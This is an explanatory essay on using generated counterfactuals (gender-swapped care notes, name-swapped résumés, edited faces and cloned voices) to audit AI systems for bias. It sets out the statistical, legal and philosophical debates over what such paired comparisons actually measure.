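# What generated counterfactuals change when they are used to audit AI systems for bias

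## What a generated counterfactual audit is

A generated counterfactual audit tests an AI system for bias. An auditor takes an input, such as a medical note, job application, photograph or voice recording, and uses a generative model (the *generator*) to produce a second version (the *generated counterfactual*). This version should show the same case with a different demographic attribute, such as a man in place of a woman or an Indian accent in place of an American one. The attribute the auditor wants to change is the *target attribute*. The auditor then gives both versions to the system being tested (the *audited system*) and compares the outputs.

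Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran such an audit on social-care records from a London local authority. Social workers there write a short portrait of each older person whose needs they assess. Rickman set aside portraits that would make no sense for the other sex, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and used Meta's language model Llama 3 to rewrite the rest with the gender swapped. An 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with reduced mobility. After checks, 617 pairs remained, and four language models, including Llama 3, summarised both versions in each pair.

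Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference by gender, but those from Google's Gemma model did. The word "unable" appeared 373 times in Gemma's summaries of men and 276 times in its summaries of women, and "complex" appeared 167 and 105 times, respectively. In one pair, an 84-year-old man living alone was described as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while a woman with the same record was described as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Care managers use such documents to help decide how quickly to act, so Rickman fears that women would wait longer or receive less care.

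The audit depends on the two versions being the same apart from gender. Rickman counted the sentences in each version and the words in each sentence, leaving out gendered words, and dropped every pair that did not match. This check catches an added or missing phrase but would miss one adjective exchanged for another, though Rickman also reports that the health and appearance terms under study occurred equally often in both versions. Llama 3 wrote the swapped notes and was also the newer model, which showed no bias in the audit. It may treat men and women more evenly in its own prose than in a social worker's, and the design cannot rule that out.

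### The correspondence audit

Researchers tested employers for discrimination long before they tested software. One early approach in the United States sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority group, to interview for the same jobs. Critics objected that training cannot make two people alike in everything but race, and that actors who know the purpose of a study may change their behavior because of it. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers replace the actors with matched written applications that differ only in a cue such as the name.

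The best-known of these experiments is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They adapted real résumés into fictitious ones and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They typically sent four résumés to each advertisement, two of each quality. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped those that members of the public in Chicago did not readily associate with the intended race.

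Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 résumés, half with White names and half with African-American names. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with African-American names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. A White name raised callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. Higher-quality résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for White names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for African-American names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. They concluded that employers consider race when they review résumés, which matches the legal definition of discrimination, and that training programmes alone may not close the gap.

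They wrote that, strictly, the effects "are about the racial soundingness of names". A name can also suggest social class, and the African-American women's names in the experiment were associated with less-educated mothers. In Massachusetts, 61.0 percent of babies with those names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70.2 percent of all African-American girls born in the state over the same years. If employers were reacting to class, names associated with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks, but within each group of names they did not. With eight or nine names per group, though, that comparison could have detected only a strong link.

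Researchers have since used this design in many countries. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. The paper applies the method to language models, as does *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), in which researchers created 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but different first and last names.

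### What the comparison measures

Statisticians describe experiments like these in terms of *potential outcomes*. Whatever the experimenter changes is the *treatment*, and every case has one outcome under each version of it. If Y stands for the outcome (a callback, a salary estimate, an urgency score), then

effect = average of [ Y(version 1) − Y(version 2) ]

where the average runs over all the cases. The difficulty is that for a person only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also have spent that year on the old one. Holland's statistical remedy relies on a piece of arithmetic: the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. Some pupils can therefore supply the average under the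 new programme and other pupils the average under the old, so long as the two sets are comparable. Random assignment is the usual way to make them so. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed this remedy, because each employer received four different résumés and never the same one under two names. Their 3.20 points is a difference between two averages.

An auditor of software seems able to observe both outcomes, because the same file can go to the same system twice, once in each version. Holland's example of this kind of case is a light switch. Most people would say they know whether the lamp is lit with the switch on and with it off, because they can try both, and that belief is reasonable unless the lamp has been flickering by itself. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, since they usually choose their words partly at random. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026)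 measured this variation in language models that scored the urgency of emergency-department cases. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, changed its score in 11.7 percent of pairs that differed in the patient's gender and first name. It changed its score about 0.4 percent of the time on a repeat of an identical input, so chance accounts for very little of the difference in that model.

Trying both versions solves Holland's problem for the file but not for the person. Being a woman for 87 years may have shaped Mrs Smith's pension, who cooks for her and what the social worker chose to write down. The swapped note changes her title and pronouns but still describes the circumstances of a woman's life, and nobody has seen the note a social worker would have written had she been a man.

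### How auditors make the pairs

In the oldest method, the auditor writes a template with blanks and fills them from a word list, without using a generator. Its strength is that anyone can list exactly what changed. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), for example, replaces the sex words and pronouns in a clinical vignette with placeholders, which a program fills to produce male, female and neutral variants. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) presents each case under eight patient identities, four races by two sexes, and keeps every other token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt the same. Young and Matthews used much the same method on 9,346 pairs, and excluded 22 cases with sex-linked conditions.

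A word list works poorly on long free text, where pronouns, titles and family relations all indicate gender, and it cannot be used to alter a face or a voice. In these cases, auditors once had to compare real files from different groups, which also differ in other ways. A collection of celebrity photographs may show men and women in different clothes and settings. Recordings of two accents may come from different microphones, and patients of two ethnic groups may write to a doctor about different things. If a system does worse on one group's files, any of these differences may be the cause. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) gave two reasons to generate faces: an auditor can change one characteristic and leave the others alone, and can test combinations of characteristics that real collections seldom contain.

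For text, the generator is a language model that rewrites the whole passage, as in Rickman's audit. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched clinical cases for sex-specific terms to exclude unsuitable ones, then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instructions and hand-picked examples and had it swap or remove the patient's gender in the rest. They also used it to make some patients sound more emotional or more hesitant. Because such rewrites may change something medically important, they repeated their analysis on the cases where the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. They concede that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove two texts clinically equivalent.

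The first of these audits to edit images used models that compress each face into a list of numbers. Denton and colleagues found the direction in the space of these numbers that separates faces with a given feature from faces without it, then moved faces along that direction to add features such as a beard or a youthful look. They chose not to do this for the label "Male" in their photographs, partly because the edit would have changed a set of features that people read as signs of gender. Current editing models take written instructions. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) prompts the model to change the face to a named race and gender and to keep the background, camera angle, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age the same.

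Telling an image editor to change only one thing doesn't ensure that it will. *GeoBiaset* (2026), a test of systems that guess where a photograph was taken, also told its editor to keep the lighting and background, but warns in its captions that the background and the subject's composition may vary from one edit to the next. Its prompt also includes "Make the person pretty", which an editor may well carry out differently for different races. Researchers stopped using actors in hiring experiments because two people differ in too many ways, and generated faces bring back some of that problem.

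Auditors can generate spoken counterfactuals by speech synthesis, voice cloning or voice conversion. Speech synthesis turns written text into a recording. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) used a synthesiser to read each passage in 16 voices, four for each combination of male or female and American or British, so that no single speaker would decide the result. Automatic classifiers identified the intended gender in 96.5 percent of the recordings and the intended accent in 94.8 percent. In roughly one recording in twenty, then, either the voice or the classifier got the accent wrong. Voice cloning synthesises speech that imitates a particular speaker. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) cloned three people with American, British and Indian accents from short recordings. Changing the clones' speed affected the results noticeably more than changing their loudness, so a difference in speed between clones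 could be mistaken for an effect of accent. Voice conversion changes whose voice an existing recording seems to be in while keeping the words. Klejch (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, used it to let people experience the same content through different vocal identities.

### What a pair might change

Suppose that Lakeisha Brooks applies for a job as a payroll manager. She is an invented applicant. Her degree is from Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, and she lives in Anacostia, a mostly Black neighbourhood of the city. Her work history has a two-year gap. An auditor who wants a White version of her application can change the name alone, or can ask a language model to rewrite the application "as a White applicant with the same qualifications". The results might look like this:

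| | Original | Name edit | Language-model rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Lakeisha Brooks | Molly Sullivan | Molly Sullivan |
| College | Howard University | Howard University | University of Maryland |
| Neighbourhood | Anacostia | Anacostia | Bethesda, a wealthy suburb |
| Career gap | "Two years caring for my mother" | "Two years caring for my mother" | "Two years of planned family leave" |

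A difference in the system's output could reflect any of three things. The first is membership of the group, here being Black in America, with whatever that has meant for schooling, housing and work. Neither edit changes that. The second is a *signal* of membership, a feature from which a reader infers the group, such as the name, the college or the neighbourhood. The third is the whole file the system receives, including every *off-target change*, meaning any other difference that the generator introduces between the versions. The career gap is a clear example, since nobody asked the model to edit it, and "planned" makes it look better. The college and the neighbourhood are harder to classify. They may be part of presenting a White applicant, or they may be stray edits that spoil the comparison.

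The gap an audit measures between male and female versions of a text can include the effects of wording that changes along with gender. In the main experiment of Keita and colleagues, the two versions of a résumé differ in name, title and pronouns, and also in a few describing phrases (the men are "technical", the women "understanding"). GPT-4o-mini gave the male versions salaries that were $899 higher on average. The researchers then gave both versions of 300 résumés identical phrases. Across the models they tested, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap wherever their effect was detectable, and the phrases for the rest.

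Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what a pair like Brooks and Sullivan can establish. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, review several of the positions, with Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment as the running case. Five views bear on generated pairs:

- The edited input is the treatment: the auditor replaced one file with another, and the difference in output is the effect of that replacement, whatever it contained.
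- The audit changes a signal of the group: a system infers race from "Molly Sullivan", and the audit measures its response to the cue, whether or not race itself can be a cause (Holland, for one, denied that it can).
- A counterfactual must include the consequences of group membership: had Brooks been White, her college, address and work history might have differed too, and the comparison should follow those differences through an explicit model of what causes what.
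- The group cannot be separated from the rest of the person: race consists partly in what names, colleges and neighbourhoods mean in a society, so nobody can change it and hold those meanings still.
- Every edit is a bundle of changes: as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue, altering an attribute in text also alters incidental wording, so the auditor has to compare the result with what a harmless paraphrase would have done.

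## The view that the edited input is the treatment

When an auditor replaces Lakeisha Brooks's application with Molly Sullivan's, nobody can doubt what the treatment was: one file took the place of another. On this view the audit is an ordinary experiment, and a better controlled one than researchers could ever run on employers. An employer reads an application alongside others, on a good day or a bad one, and may know someone from the same college. A language model called on its own receives the file and the auditor's instructions and nothing else. If an applicant's race affects the output at all, it has to do so through something in the file, and the auditor holds the whole file. The model also keeps no memory of the first version while it processes the second, so the auditor can run both. (A deployed product that searches the web or stores earlier conversations is a harder case.)

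Many researchers take the view for granted. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), for example, describes the method as "isolating specific demographic descriptors as controlled variables within a prompt". Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-ran the best-known résumé experiment, has helped argue for the view explicitly. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein wrote that, with the right requirements in place, algorithms make it easier to examine an entire decision process and so to know whether discrimination has occurred. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), the same four argued that an algorithm is easier to probe because it requires far more specificity than human decisions usually allow.

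### Taking chance out of the comparison

One complication is that a language model can give different answers to the same version of a file, each with its own probability. Auditors commonly handle this by collecting several answers per version. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), for instance, samples four.

Four runs may be too few. Suppose a system recommends an interview for Brooks in 60 percent of runs and for Sullivan in 70 percent. If 100 auditors each ran both files once, about 46 would get different answers for the two candidates, and about 18 of those 46 would see Brooks favoured. It would take many runs to reveal the ten-point gap.

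*Coupled sampling* removes much of this noise by using the same random numbers in both runs. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, set out a version that works as follows:

1. The model gives every candidate for the next word a probability.
2. The program draws a random number for each candidate from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the logarithm of that candidate's probability.
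3. The candidate with the highest total becomes the next word. Over many draws each candidate wins exactly as often as its probability says it should, so this is ordinary sampling with the element of chance kept separate.
4. The program saves what it needs to reproduce the random numbers and moves to the next word, until the answer ends.
5. The auditor changes the text and runs the model again with the same random numbers. The probabilities may now be different, but the luck is the same.

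Here is the calculation for Brooks and Sullivan, with two possible answers and two sets of random numbers:

| Random numbers | Brooks (60% yes) | Sullivan (70% yes) |
|---|---|---|
| yes 0.5, no 0.7 | yes −0.01, no −0.22: answer "yes" | yes 0.14, no −0.50: answer "yes" |
| yes 0.1, no 0.7 | yes −0.41, no −0.22: answer "no" | yes −0.26, no −0.50: answer "yes" |

In the second row, the random numbers are the same but the answers differ, so the difference must come from the files. No draw can produce the opposite result, a "yes" for Brooks and a "no" for Sullivan, because the edit raised the odds of "yes". Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. With shared random numbers, the two answers differ in only 10 percent of runs, always in Sullivan's favour, and the auditor needs about a fifth as many runs to measure the gap as precisely.

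In real use the saving is smaller and depends on how similar the two runs are. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used the method to compare two models on the same question, whereas an auditor would compare two versions of a file on the same model. The paper proved that sharing the random numbers changes which answers get paired but not each model's own distribution of answers. The method needed up to 75 percent fewer samples to compare similar models, but saved almost none when the models were very different. Changing one name in a long application ought to be a favourable case, since most of the probabilities should barely change.

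Chatzi and colleagues used the method to test for bias. They had Meta's Llama 3 8B invent census records that listed each person's sex before occupation, income and education. They then switched the sex in 114 records and had the model regenerate everything after it with the original random numbers. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell after the switch, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing the medians would have missed this pattern.

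Another of their examples fits this view less well. Llama 3 wrote a short story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and loses everything. The researchers changed the name to Maeve and replayed the same random numbers. The story began word for word as before, then diverged, and ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Since the random numbers were the same, the new name caused the new ending. But both captains are women, and it is hard to say what about the name "Maeve" led to a happy ending.

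The method also has technical limits. What the model "would have written" for a particular file depends partly on the sampling rule, because other rules could draw words with the same probabilities but pair the outputs differently. The choice of rule does not affect the average gap. Coupling requires access to the model's next-word probabilities, which outside auditors of commercial systems often lack. Later work has extended the idea to existing texts. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers random numbers that could have produced a given sentence, then reuses them after an intervention on the model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same approach to student writing and uses the recovered numbers to control how closely the new text follows the old.

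An auditor without that access can still measure how much a model's answers vary when the same input is repeated. Yang and colleagues asked two Llama 3.1 models three triage questions about each of 100 medical cases, ten times per version, and tested whether swapping the patient's gender changed the answers more than repetition did. It did on two of the three questions for the larger model and on none for the smaller one. On one of those two questions, both models' answers shifted by almost the same amount, but the shift stood out only in the larger model because its answers varied less between repetitions.

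### Two experiments on generated faces

The two best-developed designs of this kind concern faces. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) starts from the well-known finding that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on any other group. The photographs used in that test showed members of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa, and almost none of the light-skinned women in them had short hair. A system that mistook short-haired women for men could therefore appear to make errors because of dark skin.

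To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues moved faces along directions in a generator's latent space, as Denton and colleagues had done. They worked out a direction for each feature, such as skin colour or hair length, from people's ratings of 5,000 random faces. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, but removing each direction's overlap with the others largely fixed this. They then produced 1,000 grids of eight faces, each covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each image on every feature, including how fake it looked. The researchers discarded unconvincing and ambiguous faces and used the ratings to adjust for unintended changes.

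They tested two gender classifiers that they had trained. On their own collection of parliamentary portraits, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while facial hair, makeup, hair length, age and gender all mattered. The portrait results suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the generated-face results suggest adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

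The experiment offers an explanation of the disparity, but this doesn't mean that the classifiers served dark-skinned women well. If more of them wear their hair short, more of them will still be misclassified.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the approach to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They started with 100 random faces and turned each into six prototypes, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (White, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each prototype and combined the images into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people.

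There is no record of whether two generated faces belong to the same person, so nine people judged each pair. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest judgments and used the average of the other five as the correct answer. Together with the ratings of single images, these judgments came to about 555,000 human annotations.

All three research systems that Liang and colleagues tested were more accurate on White faces than on Black or East Asian faces, and one did markedly worse on Black women. Race therefore affected accuracy here, though skin colour had not affected the gender classifiers in the earlier study. The two studies tested different tasks. They also used different edits, since the earlier study changed only skin colour while Liang and colleagues changed the face's whole appearance. Liang and colleagues found the directions for their edits with an automatic classifier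 of race and gender, which Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided because they feared the classifier's own biases would affect the test. However, human ratings broadly confirmed that the edits made the intended changes.

Both teams define attributes by what observers perceive. A generated face has no person behind it, and so no gender or ethnicity beyond its appearance. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare this to the way people see the *Venus of Milo* as female, though it is marble. They point out that a face classifier learns to predict the label a casual onlooker would give. This definition also means that the auditor need not trust the generator. In one of their grids, the generator was supposed to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, so the researchers counted the face as a man's.

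Collecting people's perceptions of edited images only helps guard against the changes that someone thought to ask about. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard. They had asked raters about facial hair, so they could adjust for it. After collecting the ratings, they also found that turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which they had not asked about and which a gender classifier may well use. Liang and colleagues report that their edits could introduce flaws or alter features they had meant to leave alone.

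The instruction-following editors that auditors now use can start from a real photograph, which makes the face more realistic, but they lack the explicit map of directions.

### The "but for" test

American employment law seems to require the same kind of comparison. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against a person "because of" race, sex and certain other characteristics. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) concerned three employees who said their employers had fired them for being gay or transgender. The Court read "because of" as a "but for" test, under which sex is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for the person's sex. To apply this test, the Court wrote, one should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

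An audit with paired files looks like a procedure for carrying out that instruction, and two other parts of the ruling help the auditor. First, sex does not have to be the only or main cause. In the Court's example, one driver runs a red light, another fails to signal a turn, and both failures are but-for causes of the collision. So an employer whose system prefers Sullivan to Brooks could not defend itself just by pointing out that the career gap also counted. Second, the statute protects individuals, so an employer cannot escape liability by showing that it treats men and women equally well as groups. That favours comparing the files pair by pair, since an average gap of zero can hide large differences in both directions.

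The match is incomplete because the ruling concerns intentional differences in treatment, and a gap between two outputs is weak evidence of intent. The test also assumes that the auditor knows what the "one thing" is, and some legal scholars argue that nobody can determine this without first deciding how the employer should have behaved.

### From the effect of a file to the effect of gender

Consider two lines from an invented care record:

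- A: Mrs Smith, 87, lives alone and finds cooking difficult.
- B: Mr Smith, 87, lives alone and is unable to cook.

Suppose that a system always gives A an urgency score of 5 and B a score of 7. Replacing A with B then adds two points, and no further experiment could overturn that. But the two scores don't show whether gender adds two points. The wording accounts for the whole difference if the system would also give 7 to a Mrs Smith who "is unable to cook", and gender accounts for it if the system would give her 5.

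A careful auditor would change only "Mrs" to "Mr", which is a much better test but doesn't remove the problem entirely. The system may have responded to gender, to an association between old men living alone and widowers who never learned to cook, or just to the fact that a word changed. Yang and colleagues argue that the shift in meaning inside the model is ambiguous even though the replaced words are not. In their triage results, for example, swapping the patient's gender moved the larger model's answers by more than chance on two questions, but neither effect was distinguishable from that of a harmless paraphrase.

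Mossé and colleagues spell out the missing premise for résumé experiments. Write do(X) for setting X by intervention. Then the researchers are assuming that

P(callback | do(race 1)) − P(callback | do(race 2)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2))

The experiment measures the right-hand side of the equation, and its conclusion about the left-hand side assumes that the two are equal. They call this assumption *causal consistency* and explain it with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Because the bird pecks at every shade of red alike, repainting an object from crimson to cyan shows the effect of changing it from red to blue. If the bird responded differently to different shades, the same test would show only the effect of changing crimson to cyan.

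Auditors have to find out whether the systems they audit are like that bird, and there are signs that many are not. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, recommend paired prompts with the random settings under control, much as this view would. They also compared how one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of text. Its use of stereotyped words exceeded a 5 percent limit for every group when it continued a story, but stayed under the limit for every group when it wrote a human-resources memo. An auditor who had used only one of these prompts would have reported either a general failure or a clean result, and either report would have been accurate for that prompt.

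Coupled sampling and larger samples make the right-hand side of the equation more precise, but they don't support the premise that the two sides are equal. The ratings in the face experiments can make that premise more plausible, since they are evidence that the faces differed in the intended way and in few others, though the earrings show how the premise can fail.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. If lines A and B came from assessments of people with equal needs, a system that scores them differently has a fault, and a care manager would have reason to distrust it without knowing whether "Mr" or "unable" caused the difference. Someone who wants to repair the fault or bring a claim of sex discrimination has to know which word caused it.

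## The view that the audit changes a signal of the group

Replacing Lakeisha Brooks's name with Molly Sullivan's changes a few letters in a file, and it would not test for racial discrimination if the names carried no information about race. On this view, the test depends on what a reader infers from the name. Researchers arrived at this idea through a long argument about whether race can be a cause at all.

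### Whether race can be a cause

Holland's 1986 paper restricted causes to things that could be treatments in a conceivable experiment, even an unethical or impossibly expensive one. Statisticians shortened this rule to "no causation without manipulation". Holland compared three explanations of a woman's good exam result: her teacher coached her, she studied, and she is a woman. The coaching can be a cause because the teacher could have withheld it. Studying is a doubtful case because it is voluntary, and an experimenter cannot simply impose it. Being a woman cannot be a cause because changing it would leave a different individual from the one who sat the exam. The third explanation can only mean that women did better than men.

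By the same rule, "the employer rejected Brooks because she is Black" is not a causal claim, although discrimination law depends on claims of that form. The computer scientist Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. On this view, sex is a cause because height and hormone levels depend on it, and experiments are just a convenient way to discover such dependencies. The economist Heckman (2005), in *The Scientific Model of Causality*, argued that statisticians confuse defining a counterfactual with learning about causes from data. A researcher may be able to say what it would mean for Brooks to have been White without being able to observe it. The philosopher Clark Glymour took the same side. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, summarise the position as holding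 that an imagined intervention that simply sets race to some value is enough to define race's effect.

Pearl's main example was obesity. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because diet and exercise can bring a person to the same weight with different consequences for survival. Pearl answered that the effect of obesity refers to an ideal intervention, as if Nature added fat to a muscle and left everything else alone. Similarly, nobody can change a tyre's pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, yet it makes sense to ask how pressure affects the ride. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), Pearl concluded that researchers need not separate variables that people can manipulate from those they cannot.

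The philosopher Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, leaves open whether some causes are beyond manipulation, but points out that a variable like race often allows too many possible interventions. A researcher could alter a person's appearance, alter how the people in one office see that person, or imagine the person living in a society without racial disparities. These would be different experiments with different results, and some would be irrelevant. Changing a child's race by editing genes before birth, even if it were possible, would be the wrong experiment for a woman whom an employer turned down last week. If she had lived her whole life as a member of another race, she might never have applied for the job.

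Pearl's answer works well for tyre pressure because physics defines pressure independently of the ways people change it. Race has no agreed definition of that kind, so an instruction to set race to "White" and leave everything else alone doesn't specify a single experiment, and an auditor has to say which one was run.

### Moving the treatment to something an auditor can change

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, defined the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of a person's race, rather than the race itself. An experimenter can change a perception, for example by changing a name. This definition also addresses a problem of timing. If a researcher compares Black and White defendants with the same criminal record, but earlier discrimination helped create those records, holding them equal hides part of the effect of race. In a blog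 post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner proposed that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so the researcher may hold equal whatever happened before then.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, turned this into a formula for cases with two successive decisions. A police officer decides whom to arrest and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads the report and decides whom to charge. The effect they want to measure is

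effect = average, over arrested people, of [ Y(prosecutor perceives Black) − Y(prosecutor perceives White) ]

where Y is the charging decision. They imagine an experiment in which someone edits the report so that "white" reads "Black". The officer may have discriminated in making the arrest, but the contents of the report were settled before the prosecutor saw them, so the prosecutor's own response to race remains measurable.

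Rickman's audit of care records fits this scheme closely. The social worker corresponds to the officer, and the model that summarises the note corresponds to the prosecutor. Any bias in how the social worker described Mrs Smith stays in both versions, so the comparison captures only the bias that the summarising model adds. But the scheme requires the rest of the note to stay the same when the perceived gender changes, and a generator that rewords the rest breaks that condition.

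Weinberger agrees that perception matters but thinks Greiner and Rubin tie the test too closely to one observer and one moment. Bertrand and Mullainathan didn't know, and didn't need to know, how many people read each résumé or when each reader first thought about the applicant's race. Perception also can't simply replace race in a causal account of hiring. An employer's perception today can't explain why the applicant went to a worse school fifteen years ago, but the applicant's race might, through other people's discrimination.

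In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, the political scientists Sen and Wasow (2016) divided race into elements, some of which a researcher can change. They proposed two research designs, one that exposes decision-makers to a racial cue and one that compares members of the same group who differ in a single element, such as skin tone. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), also titled *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, describe the approach as a "partial solution" to the problem of manipulability. The importance of an element can vary by place. The slides report that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

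This suits auditors, who usually change one element at a time. Weinberger objects that the metaphor doesn't explain why they change it in a particular way. If a name is simply one of the sticks, then replacing Emily with Anne changes that stick just as replacing Emily with Lakisha does, but only the second replacement tests anything about race. The name matters because of the information it gives about the rest of the bundle. Weinberger therefore treats the name as a stand-in for race and separate from it.

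### Signal manipulation

Weinberger's own account uses three variables: the category (race), the signal (a name) and the outcome (a callback). In its simplest form the causal graph is

race → name → callback

Each arrow means that the thing on its right depends on the thing on its left. Race influences which name parents choose, and the name influences what the employer does.

In the standard theory of causal graphs, an intervention on a variable cuts every arrow that leads into it. A researcher who randomly assigns people to take a drug makes their drug-taking independent of their prior health, habits and other characteristics. This independence makes the experiment informative, but it seems to ruin a test of discrimination. If a researcher assigns a name at random, the name is no longer evidence of the applicant's race, and an employer who knew about the assignment would have no reason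 to infer race from it.

The employer doesn't know that the experimenter assigned the name. Outside the experiment, names depend on race, and the employer reads the résumé with that link in mind. The experimenter relies on this link by giving the applicant a name they would plausibly have had as a member of the other group. Weinberger calls this a *signal manipulation*. The name varies as it would if race varied, although nobody's race changes.

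Weinberger argues that race can be a social creation and still be distinct from the signals by which people detect it, much as a painting's authenticity is distinct from its label. A researcher who wants to know what authenticity adds to a painting's price cannot turn a forgery into an original, but could label a genuine painting a forgery and see what buyers bid. The label would affect bids because buyers care about who painted the picture and labels are usually accurate evidence of that.

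A manipulation can block a signal without changing its content. In one study that Weinberger discusses, researchers compared police traffic stops in daylight with stops after dark, when officers could less easily see a driver's race before deciding to stop the car. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race. Darkness interrupted the signal, though nobody altered the drivers' appearance. Gourabathina and colleagues did something similar in text when they had GPT-4o remove a patient's gender from a case.

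In a fuller graph of hiring, race also affects qualifications, through earlier discrimination in schools and workplaces, and qualifications affect callbacks. A name swap does not change qualifications, so it leaves this path out. Weinberger acknowledges that leaving it out depends on the moral assumption that an employer who weighs qualifications is not thereby discriminating.

The result of a name swap counts as an effect of race only if the reader takes the name as evidence of race and the name brings in nothing else that affects the decision. The second condition can fail because parents of different social classes choose different names. Adding the parents' class to the graph therefore puts an arrow from class to the name. Three arrows then leave the name, one to the race the reader infers, one to the class the reader infers, and one to everything else about the name, such as its familiarity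 or ease of pronunciation. All three lead to the callback. The experimenter cuts the arrows into the name but not the arrows out of it, so the measured gap is the sum of all three paths. It is the effect of perceived race only if the other two contribute nothing.

Weinberger gives no method for separating race from class. Experimenters have to decide what belongs to race before they choose the names, and Weinberger thinks sociologists and historians are often better placed to judge this.

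### Files with several signals

Changing the name on Brooks's application leaves Howard University and Anacostia in place. Weinberger points out that the résumé experiment would not have worked if employers could still have inferred race from the neighbourhood or the college after the name changed. Brooks's edited file contains contradictory evidence of race, so a small gap between the results for the two versions might mean only that the system still classified the applicant as Black.

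Changing the college as well makes the signal clearer, but a degree is also a qualification. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided much of this problem by writing fictitious résumés. Auditors who use generated counterfactuals usually start from real records and have to deal with whatever signals those records contain. A generator can change all the signals at once, but the auditors still have to decide which ones an employer may legitimately consider.

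Faces and voices are harder still. Weinberger's example is a stage play. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics wondered whether viewers had judged Hillary Clinton more harshly because she was a woman. They had a male actor perform Clinton's part and a female actor perform Donald Trump's, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. This could mean that Clinton's gender had not hurt her, or that people read the same smile differently on a man. In the second case, a fair test would have had the male actor smile less, and perhaps stand and speak differently too.

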